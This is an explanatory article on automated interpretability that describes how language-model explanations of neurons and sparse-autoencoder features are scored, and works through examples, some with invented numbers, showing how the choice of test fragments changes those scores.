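# How the choice of test examples changes the score of a neuron explanation

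## How a neuron explanation is written and scored

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes thousands of intermediate numbers at each token to predict the next one. Many of these numbers come from neurons, small components that each combine their inputs into a single value at each token, called an activation. Some neurons have high activations on text that a person can describe in a few words, such as the names of fruit. Researchers studying how these models work at first looked for such descriptions by hand.

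Inspecting neurons by hand is slow, and large models have very many of them. In May 2023 OpenAI proposed using language models instead. One model, the explainer, is given text on which the neuron is active and writes a short explanation. Another model, the simulator, gets only that explanation and some new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The closer the predictions are to the recorded activations, the higher the explanation's score. The same procedure works for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are described later in this section. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

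### The OpenAI study of May 2023

The original case is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. They wanted a number that anyone could compute in the same way for every neuron, so that OpenAI could compare parts of the network, see where the explanations were poor, and check whether a change to the method improved them.

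According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and, for each neuron, kept the 20 fragments on which it was most active. The explainer, GPT-4, then received five fragments that strongly activated the neuron, with one token per line and its activation beside it. According to Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the team set negative activations to zero, then scaled the positive ones and rounded them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. For neurons active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, a modified prompt listed only the tokens with non-zero values, so that GPT-4 did not have to find them among many zeros. The team had also tried showing GPT-4 random fragments, but the strongly activating ones worked better.

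GPT-4 answered with a short phrase. In a fresh prompt, GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. It received that phrase and a new fragment without its activations, and had to predict a value from 0 to 10 for every token. The simulator can write out these values one token at a time, which is slow. A faster method gets them all at once. The prompt contains the whole fragment with each activation marked as unknown, and the researcher reads off the probability that the model gives to each number from 0 to 10 at each position. The predicted activation is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities, so if the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 6, the prediction is 3. This method needs the model's probabilities for the tokens of the prompt, which companies that sell access to closed models often withhold.

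The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activations. Bills and colleagues computed it on two kinds of test set, one with five random fragments and one with five of the fragments that activated the neuron most strongly plus five random ones. They also tried ablation scoring, a more direct test in which they put the predicted activations into the running model and measured how much its output changed. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, and they found the correlation a reasonable substitute.

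OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Most scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about a third of one per cent, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI takes a score that high to mean that, by GPT-4's estimate, the explanation captures most of what the neuron does on the text that activates it most strongly. This leaves open how well the explanation fits weaker activations, or text on which the neuron is inactive. Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined this a few months later in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all the text that fits it and on no other text, and found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

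The software index Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy of the description of OpenAI's release, which lists the code, a viewer, the explanations with their simulated activations, and three sets of recorded text fragments for each neuron: those that activated it most strongly, samples from several levels of activation, and a random sample. Anyone can therefore take an old explanation and score it again on different text. Explanations for GPT-2 Small followed in July 2023, but they were made by a slightly different method, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL. The recorded activations also contain small errors, because OpenAI had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly wrong version of one mathematical function, as it reported in August 2023. For GPT-2 Small, the median error in an activation was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.17.

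### What the correlation measures

Write $a_i$ for the recorded activation at token $i$ and $p_i$ for the predicted one, with $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ for their averages. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

$$
r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}.
$$

OpenAI's code computes the sums over the pooled tokens of all the test fragments, as Chen notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026). The result lies between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, 0 means there is no linear relation, and a negative score means the simulator tended to predict high values where the unit's activation was low.

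Suppose a unit is active on names of fruit, and a four-token fragment reads "she bought ripe cherries", with recorded activations 0, 0, 0 and 8. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 0 and 4 scores a perfect 1, although its prediction for "cherries" is half the recorded value, because adding a constant to all the predictions or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the score. If the simulator also predicts 4 for "ripe", the score drops to 0.58. If it predicts 4 for "ripe" and 0 for every other token, the score is −0.33.

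Strong activations affect the score much more than weak ones, because the formula multiplies distances from the average. Suppose the recorded values are 0, 2, 0 and 8. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 0 and 8 scores 0.97, while one that predicts 0, 2, 0 and 0 scores −0.09. An explanation can therefore leave out a unit's weaker activity and still score well, provided the test set contains strong activations that it predicts correctly. If the unit doesn't activate on any test token, the recorded values do not vary, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

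All of these quantities depend on the fragments in the test set. Changing the fragments changes the averages, the spread and the opportunities for error, so the same explanation of the same neuron can receive a different score.

### Features of sparse autoencoders

Many neurons resist short explanations because they are polysemantic, meaning that they are active in several unrelated contexts. One proposed cause is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a simple version. The SAE takes the list of numbers $x$ that the language model holds at one token and computes from it a list of feature activations $c$,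 none of them negative. It then rebuilds an approximation $\hat x$ by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training minimises

$$
\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\alpha\|c\|_1 .
$$

The first term is the error of the copy. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\alpha$, so training favours features that are active only where they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations at each token.

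A feature is inactive on most tokens. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of up to 262,000 features, of which only a few dozen were active at any token. If about 50 features out of 131,000 are active at each token, the average feature is active on roughly one token in 2,600. Many features are active even less often. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through one such SAE, in stretches of 256 tokens, 15% of the features in an average layer were never active.

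Cunningham and colleagues scored their features with the 2023 procedure almost unchanged. They used GPT-4 as the explainer but GPT-3.5 as the simulator, because OpenAI did not make GPT-4's token probabilities available at the time. Their test set was ten 64-token fragments, or 640 tokens. A random sample of that size will most likely contain no activity for a feature that is active on one token in 2,600.

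### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation involves predicting a number at every token, which takes a lot of compute when there are millions of features. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, argued that this much detail is also unnecessary for SAE features, because when a feature is nearly always inactive, the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. They therefore treated an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier and proposed four tests that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing. The model that answers these tests is called the scorer, a term that also covers simulators.

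In detection, the scorer is given the explanation and a few whole fragments, and predicts which fragments activate the unit. It does not have to identify the token responsible. One worked example in the prompt has the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The scorer should accept a fragment about a tight end and reject one about a defensive end.

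Fuzzing tests an explanation at the level of individual tokens. The scorer is given fragments with some tokens marked and labels each one by whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In the first version, which EleutherAI published in July 2024, the wrong items were fragments that activate the neuron but have the wrong tokens marked. Other pipelines instead mark tokens in fragments that don't activate the neuron.

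A common way to score either test is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on positive items and its accuracy on negative items. Other papers, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures, so neither is on the same scale as a correlation, where chance is 0.

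Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of detection, fuzzing and simulation with 100 fragments per feature and the open model Llama 3.1 70B as scorer:

| Test | The scorer supplies | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | yes or no for each fragment | 17,000 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | yes or no for each set of marked tokens | 19,600 | $676 |
| Simulation, all at once | a value for each token | 104,900 | $3,600 |
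| Simulation, token by token | a value for each token | 496,900 | $18,700 |

Detection and fuzzing are imperfect substitutes for simulation and for each other. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing scores track simulation scores more closely because both depend on identifying the right token, but there are large exceptions. One explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to recognise a marked piece of an address, and 0.19 on simulation, where it had to work out which piece would activate the feature. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it identified the right kind of word but included too little about the contexts in which such words activate the feature.

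### Two samples of text

Every version of the procedure uses one sample of text to write the explanation and another to test it. The two samples are easy to confuse because both usually include some of the text fragments that activate the unit most strongly.

The sample of fragments given to the explainer affects the explanation it writes. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the word "buffer" and related words. Given only the strongest fragments, the explainer described buffers as things that separate or protect. Given fragments from the whole range of activation, it wrote a looser explanation that also covered "buff" and the television heroine Buffy. The looser explanation scored higher, with 0.95 against 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.93 against 0.74 on detection. A wider sample does not always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest fragments led to an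 explanation that scored 0.89 on both tests, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored little better than chance.

The scoring sample is used after the explanation is written. It determines which of the explanation's successes and failures count toward the score, but it cannot make the explanation better or worse.

The two samples must not share fragments. An explainer that is given five fragments about a court case in Ohio may write "court cases in Ohio", and this explanation will score well if it is tested on the same five fragments, whatever the unit does on other text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored explanations on five other strong fragments that the explainer had not been given. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which follows the defaults of the public benchmark SAEBench, likewise builds two disjoint sets for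 each feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the two samples from different articles, which also prevents overlapping fragments, or neighbouring sentences on the same topic, from being split between the samples.

Even careful recent work differs widely in how it chooses the scoring sample. The two papers from 2026 show the explainer similar material, about ten of the most strongly activating fragments and some others on which the feature is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* then tests the explanation on up to 50 activating fragments and 50 non-activating ones, whereas *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses twelve fragments chosen for their activation and two random ones.

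## Coverage, specificity and a worked example of how the sample changes the score

An explanation can be too broad and fit text on which the unit is inactive, or too narrow and leave out text on which the unit is active. A scoring sample can expose one of these faults and hide the other. In OpenAI's 2023 study, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were overly broad. A later OpenAI paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), describes the unit as active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and says that an explanation fitting every "stop" still gets a high score. EleutherAI reused the case with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". This example is simple enough to work through with invented numbers.

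### Coverage, specificity and precision

The arithmetic is easier if a unit counts as either active or silent on a fragment, however strong the activation, as it does in the detection test of Paulo and colleagues. Every test fragment then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Unit active | Unit silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the explanation** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Does not fit** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

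Three shares follow from the counts:

$$
\text{coverage}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad
\text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP},\qquad
\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.
$$

Coverage is the share of activating examples that the explanation fits, and it falls when the explanation is too narrow. Specificity is the share of non-activating examples that the explanation excludes. Precision is the share of fitting examples that activate the neuron. When the explanation is too broad, specificity and precision both fall, though often by very different amounts.

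*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the three pets. The explanation "dog" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.67, while "animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a coverage of 1. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. Both measures are needed to identify it as the best explanation, because it ties with "animal" on coverage and with "dog" on precision.

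### When the names change places

These definitions treat the explanation as a predictor of the unit. Many papers turn this round and treat the unit as a detector of the concept, asking how well its activity reveals that the concept is present. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the choice is arbitrary and that it swaps false positives with false negatives. The same share then has a different name:

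| Share | Explanation predicts the unit | Unit detects the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Active fragments that fit | coverage, recall, sensitivity | precision |
| Fitting fragments on which the unit is active | precision | recall, sensitivity |
| Silent fragments that do not fit | specificity | negative predictive value |
| Non-fitting fragments on which the unit is silent | negative predictive value | specificity |

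*SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark built on artificial data in which the true concepts are known. It scores each SAE feature as a detector of the concept it best matches. The precision it reports is therefore coverage as defined above.

Other papers use these words more loosely. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, uses "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. To measure this, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each feature against the proposed description. The feature was active in all of these examples, so the ratings measure coverage and not how often the concept occurs without the feature.

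"Sensitivity" is also used inconsistently. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of SAEs called crosscoders, uses it to mean coverage. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use it for how reliably a feature is active on text that resembles its activating examples, which is close to precision. The safest way to interpret such a score is to check its denominator. A share of the text on which the unit is active is coverage, and a share of the text that fits the concept is precision.

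*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists two properties among the criteria researchers use to decide that a unit has a single meaning: it is active on a coherent set of inputs, and it reliably detects a particular concept. A unit can meet only one of these criteria. The "stop" feature, for example, is active on a coherent set of phrases but is a poor detector of the word "stop".

### The "stop" feature on all text

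Suppose a corpus contains a million fragments and the feature is active on 100 of them, 60 with "stop" after "don't" and 40 with "stop" after "won't". The feature is then active on 0.01% of fragments. This is at the upper end of what Paulo and colleagues describe for SAE features, which are active in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. The word "stop" occurs in 1,000 fragments, including those 100. Suppose also that the scorer never misjudges whether a fragment fits an explanation, so every error comes from the explanation.

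| Explanation | TP | FP | FN | TN | Coverage | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: "the word stop" | 100 | 900 | 0 | 999,000 | 1.00 | 0.9991 | 0.10 |
| Narrow: "stop after don't" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 999,900 | 0.60 | 1.0000 | 1.00 |

The broad explanation is wrong about nine in ten of the fragments it fits, but its specificity is 99.91% because nearly a million fragments have nothing to do with stopping and are easy to exclude. A high specificity is therefore weak evidence that an explanation of a rare feature is precise. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports mean sensitivity and specificity of at least 88%, based on ten strongly activating tokens and fifteen random ones for each feature. If a unit is active on one fragment in 10,000, a specificity of 88% means that the explanation wrongly fits about 1,200 fragments for each one that activates the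 unit. Some of the 12% shortfall may be due to mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, but fifteen random items are too few to tell. A sample of that size would also give the broad "stop" explanation a perfect specificity about 98.5% of the time.

When every value is 0 or 1, the Pearson correlation can be computed from the four counts:

$$
r=\frac{TP\,TN-FN\,FP}{\sqrt{(FP+TP)(FN+TP)(FP+TN)(FN+TN)}}.
$$

For the broad explanation this gives

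$$
r=\frac{100\times 999{,}000}{\sqrt{1{,}000\times 100\times 999{,}900\times 999{,}000}}\approx 0.32,
$$

and for the narrow one

$$
r=\frac{60\times 999{,}900}{\sqrt{60\times 100\times 999{,}900\times 999{,}940}}\approx 0.77.
$$

On all text, then, the narrow explanation is clearly better, although it misses 40% of the feature's activity.

### Why the correlation is close to a square root

In both cases, the correlation is almost exactly the square root of precision times coverage, so we can closely approximate it without the large numbers. The square root of 0.10 × 1.00 is 0.32, and the square root of 1.00 × 0.60 is 0.77.

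To see why, divide the top and bottom of the formula by TN:

$$
r=\frac{TP-\dfrac{FP\cdot FN}{TN}}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)\left(1+\dfrac{FP}{TN}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{FN}{TN}\right)}}.
$$

If the true negatives vastly outnumber both kinds of error, the fractions with TN underneath almost disappear, and what remains is

$$
r\approx\frac{TP}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)}}=\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{coverage}}.
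$$

In *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, Crall (2023) proves that the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) approaches this mean as the number of true negatives grows, and includes a version of the proof checked in the proof language Lean. Ecologists already knew the relation from comparing where two species occur. Adding swamps and city streets, where neither of two meadow flowers grows, to a survey should not make the flowers look more closely associated. Similarly, adding irrelevant text to an already large corpus has little effect on the correlation for a rare feature.

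The approximation also holds only if the explanation excludes most text. A vague explanation such as "English prose" might fit half of the corpus, and FP would then no longer be small compared with TN. Real simulation scores also depart from the approximation because they use graded activations and give the strongest ones extra weight. The approximation is still useful for checking what a score implies. With on-or-off activity, a correlation of 0.8 over all text requires precision times coverage to reach 0.64, so an explanation with full coverage would need a precision of at least 0.64, while the broad explanation has a precision of only 0.10.

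In a small test the true negatives no longer dominate, and it helps to have an exact expression. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives one in terms of precision $P$, coverage $C$, specificity $S$ and negative predictive value $N$:

$$
r=\sqrt{P\,C\,S\,N}-\sqrt{(1-P)(1-C)(1-S)(1-N)}.
$$

For a rare feature measured over all text, $S$ and $N$ are nearly 1 and can be ignored. In a test with a few dozen fragments, they can be much lower, and whoever assembles the test largely determines their values.

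### The same explanations on small samples

Few researchers have the resources to score an explanation on a million fragments. The table compares the result on all text with three smaller tests. The middle columns apply if the ten strongest fragments have the same mix as the feature's activity overall, six with "don't" and four with "won't". The last column shows the narrow explanation's result if all ten have "don't".

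| Test set | Broad | Narrow | Narrow, if all ten strongest have "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text (correlation) | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ten strongest (number that fit) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ten strongest, ten random (correlation) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ten strongest, ten random, ten near-misses (correlation) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

If the sample contains only the ten strongest fragments, the feature is active on every item. There are then no inactive examples on which the broad explanation could be wrong, and the correlation is undefined. The number of fragments that fit the explanation estimates only its coverage of the strong activations. The same is true when people do the scoring. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises earlier studies in which raters saw only a neuron's most strongly activating inputs and judged how well a description matched them, which measures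 only recall.

Ten random fragments supply silent examples, but hardly ever the ones that matter. The chance that at least one of them contains "stop" is $1-0.999^{10}$, or about 1%. In nearly every test both explanations will exclude all ten. The broad one then has ten true positives, ten true negatives and no errors, for a correlation of 1.00. The fully correct explanation, "stop after don't or won't", would get no more. The narrow one has six true positives, four false negatives and ten true negatives, which gives

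$$
r=\frac{6\times 10}{\sqrt{6\times 10\times 10\times 14}}\approx 0.65.
$$

The small test reverses the ranking from the full corpus. The narrow explanation misses four in ten active fragments. On the full corpus, these misses lower its score only through coverage, but in the small test they also lower its negative predictive value, because four of the fourteen fragments it rejects are active. The small test also leaves out the broad explanation's 900 false positives.

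Huang, Geiger and colleagues make the same point in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation's precision is 0.50 on a test that contains the two years equally often. If one fragment in 1,000 contains "2001", a test with five random fragments will reveal the error only about once in 200 tries. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring measures for faults of this kind and found that correlation on a top-and-random sample often fails to penalise explanations that are too broad.

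Including ten near-misses in the sample puts the narrow explanation back ahead of the broad one. The near-misses here are fragments that contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, which a word search would find in this simple case. The broad explanation fits all ten, so it now has as many false positives as true positives, and its correlation falls to 0.50. The narrow explanation fits none of them, and its correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.71.

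The scores depend on how many near-misses the tester adds. With four, the broad explanation still scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.68. With five, the narrow one scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.67. With 90, which matches the corpus's ratio of nine near-misses to each active fragment, the broad explanation scores 0.10 and the narrow one 0.76. A near-miss test can show that an explanation is too broad, but its score does not estimate the correlation on all text.

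Changing the measure can also reverse the ranking. On all text, the broad explanation has a balanced accuracy (here the average of coverage and specificity) of more than 0.99, against 0.80 for the narrow one, because 900 errors among almost a million silent fragments barely affect specificity. So a broad explanation can score higher on this measure even when the test covers the complete corpus. On the 30-fragment test with near-misses, the narrow explanation leads by 0.80 to 0.75.

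The choice of test examples has had a similar effect on scores for real units. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares several descriptions of SAE features related to the first letter of a word. When every group supplied the same number of test tokens, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. The paper attributes the gap to the sample, which does not penalise broad descriptions. This case is less clear-cut than the "stop" example because the features were themselves broader than the first letter, typically active on 2.7 times as many tokens.

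### When the strongest fragments are all alike

If all ten of the strongest fragments contain "don't", the two explanations tie at 10 of 10 on the top-only test and at 1.00 on the top-and-random test. Adding near-misses separates them, but the narrow explanation still gets a perfect score even though it misses 40 of the feature's 100 activating fragments. Near-misses only reveal that an explanation is too broad, so a test for narrowness must include activating fragments that the explanation leaves out.

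If the feature is consistently a little more active after "don't" than after "won't", the ten strongest fragments will all contain "don't", and repeating the test on the same corpus will give the same misleading result. If the ten active fragments were drawn at random instead, they would all contain "don't" only about once in 230 draws.

The corpus can also lack the fragments that would expose an error. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the corpus, the explainer will probably leave out that condition, and its explanation will still get a perfect score. Even scoring every fragment in the corpus would not reveal the error. When the researchers compared descriptions with known text patterns, about half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest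 were too broad to varying degrees.

### What the score is meant to certify

Before choosing any fragments, a user therefore has to decide whether to use the score to test the explanation on the strong cases, on all the cases or at the boundary.

Strong examples may be enough for someone who wants a rough label for a feature's most prominent behaviour. "The word stop" correctly describes all ten of the strongest fragments, and a test on only the strongest examples supports that limited claim. But someone who wants to know what the feature's activation in a new document means needs an explanation that covers the whole range of activity, because that activation may well be weak. Testing this coverage requires activating examples from the whole range.

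The boundary matters most to someone who wants to use the feature as a detector. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that appears to respond to harmful requests. Even if all its activating examples are harmful requests, it may not be active on every harmful request. To find out, a researcher has to start from text that fits the description and count how often the feature is active. If a researcher drew twenty of the 1,000 fragments that contain "stop", the feature would be active on about two of them, which would immediately show that the broad explanation has low precision.

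Huang and colleagues did this for 300 of the GPT-2 XL explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, and they searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average coverage was 0.50. These results are for neurons in older models, but SAE features with high scores can have the same weakness. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a feature's activating examples, without any explanation, and had it write ten similar texts. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. Human raters saw a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from its real activating examples, compared with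 83% for genuine activating examples. A better-worded explanation may not help with such features, because people cannot tell the texts that activate them from some that don't.

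## Scoring on the strongest activations

A top-only test uses only the fragments on which the unit is most active. When a rater judges whole fragments, as in the "stop" example, the test measures only coverage at the top of the activation range, so even the explanation "text" would get a perfect score.

Simulation on the same fragments is a harder test. If a unit is active on only one token in each of twenty 64-token fragments, it is silent on the other 1,260 tokens. The explanation "text" gives a simulator no reason to predict more activity at one token than at another, so it would score close to zero. Chen derives a formula for the simulation score that has a separate term for differences between tokens of the same fragment, distinct from differences between fragments.

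However, all of these silent tokens come from text near a strong activation. A neuron might fire on "stop" only when it follows "don't". A fragment containing "don't stop" seldom contains a second "stop" without "don't", so the explanation "the word stop" would still score well. EleutherAI uses this example to argue that simulation is biased toward coverage.

The top examples can also cover very different shares of a unit's activity. Bills and colleagues kept the 20 strongest of 50,000 fragments, or 0.04%. For a neuron that is active on most fragments, those 20 show only the extreme top of its range, but for a feature that is active on only 20 fragments, they include all of its activity in the corpus. Rarely active features are common. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues ran through a large SAE, about 15% of the features in an average layer were active at least once but no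 more than 200 times. Forty examples of such a feature would include at least a fifth of its activity.

### Sampling by tenths

To find out how well an explanation does on weaker activations, a tester can rank all the activating fragments by strength, divide them into ten groups of equal size (deciles), and draw the same number from each, a method called stratified sampling. Because the groups are the same size, the plain average of their results estimates the explanation's coverage of all the activating fragments. A simple random sample of the activating fragments estimates the same thing, but about 35% of the time a random sample of ten will include none from the strongest tenth.

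Dividing fragments into equal groups is different from dividing the activation range into equal steps. If a unit's activations run from 0 to 10 and the tester divides them at every whole number, the lowest steps will usually hold most of the fragments, so drawing equally from each step gives strong activations far more than their share. The tester can also draw fragments with a probability that rises with their activation. Tian and colleagues collected five examples of each feature this way, along with its ten strongest. These last two methods are reasonable for a user who cares more about strong activations, but the average no longer estimates coverage of the whole range unless the tester reweights it.

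Paulo and colleagues used tenths to compare explanations written from different samples. They took more than 500 SAE features, and for this comparison used an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and also scored them. In the standard set-up it was shown 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, which came from the strongest activations, from all activations at random, or in fixed numbers from each band of strength. The test was the same in every case: 100 activating examples, ten from each tenth, and 100 silent ones. The median scores were:

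| Examples used to write the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from all activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The embedding score comes from a small model that measures how similar each example is to the explanation, and it is an AUC.

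These differences are small compared with those between features. The middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83 for explanations written from the strongest examples, and from 0.69 to 0.87 for those written from every band. On the embedding score, the explanations written from the strongest examples did better. From the medians alone, a reader might conclude that the sample hardly matters.

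Every kind of explanation became less accurate toward the weakest tenth of activations, but accuracy fell faster for explanations written from the strongest examples. These explanations were also narrower, with lower coverage and higher specificity, meaning they were better at excluding text on which the neuron was silent. Explanations written from the whole range tended to be too broad.

A single accuracy figure largely conceals this trade. With as many silent examples as activating ones, accuracy is the average of coverage and specificity, so a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. The following numbers are invented, but the two accuracies match the median fuzzing scores in the table above:

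| Explanation written from | Coverage, strongest tenth | Coverage, all tenths | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Whole range | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Here coverage differs by 0.16 and accuracy by only 0.04. A test on the strongest tenth alone would put the narrow explanation slightly ahead. Paulo and colleagues criticise the usual procedure for this, since researchers write explanations from top examples and test them on a small part of the activation range. They also found that explanations written from a broad sample sometimes fit the strongest examples less well, so a test on only those examples can both hide the narrower explanation's weakness and favour it.

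For a single feature, the breakdown by tenths is imprecise. Each tenth has only ten examples, so coverage is measured in steps of 0.1, with a standard error of up to 0.16. The averages across all 500 features are much more precise because they use 5,000 examples for each tenth. A single explanation is therefore better judged by combining neighbouring tenths or testing more examples.

### An earlier comparison, and a limit of both

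EleutherAI had made a similar comparison in July 2024, with more ways of choosing the examples shown to the explainer. The explainer received the 10, 20 or 40 strongest examples; 20 or 40 drawn from the strongest 200; 10, 20 or 40 drawn from the whole activation range; or 20 from the strongest 200 and 20 from the whole range. The detection test used five activating examples from each activation decile and twenty non-activating examples. On GPT-2 features, explanations written from the strongest examples alone were narrow and scored lower than those written from the whole range.

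EleutherAI said this makes sense because an explanation should score higher when the examples used to write it resemble those used to test it. The same is true of the later study. A test that weights every tenth equally favours explanations written from every tenth, just as a top-only test favours explanations written from the top. So neither comparison shows which way of writing explanations is better for every purpose. The more useful finding is that narrower explanations are better at excluding text that doesn't activate the neuron but miss more weak activations. This describes the explanations themselves, and users can decide whether it is worse to include inactive text or to miss weak activations.

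Some newer tools have adopted the wider sample. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system that helps people find faulty explanations, takes activating examples from four bands of strength for each of 16,384 features.

### How much of a unit's effect lies below the top

Low coverage of weak activations would matter little if those activations had almost no effect on the model. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of prediction error, changed on each image in a standard test collection. The impact $I(x)$ of a neuron on an image $x$ is the average of its effects on accuracy and on loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. They then ranked the $N$ images from the strongest activation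 to the weakest and calculated what share of the total impact came from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$
TI(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}|I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|I(x_{(i)})|}.
$$

The vertical bars mean that helpful and harmful effects both count. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the impact. The averages over all layers were:

| Images, strongest first | Share of total impact | Impact per image, relative to the average |
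|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 1.5 times |

Images that activate a neuron strongly have more impact, by a factor of nearly nine at the very top, but there are so few of them that they account for very little of the neuron's total impact. One well-known method describes neurons using only the top 15 images, which account for less than 0.3% of the impact. The strongest tenth of the images accounted for 12% of the impact in the first layer, little more than an equal share, and for 39% in the last group of layers.

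These figures do not transfer directly to SAE features. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing where it is already zero, so if a feature is silent on 99.99% of text, all of its effect is on the remaining 0.01%. The image study cannot show how that effect is divided between strong and weak activations. The size of the activations gives a rough idea, since each feature adds its direction to the copy in proportion to its activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on ten tokens and of 2 on ninety. Each strong token contributes five times as much as a weak one, but the ten strong tokens together supply only 100 of the 280 units of total activation, or 36%, and the weak tokens supply the rest.

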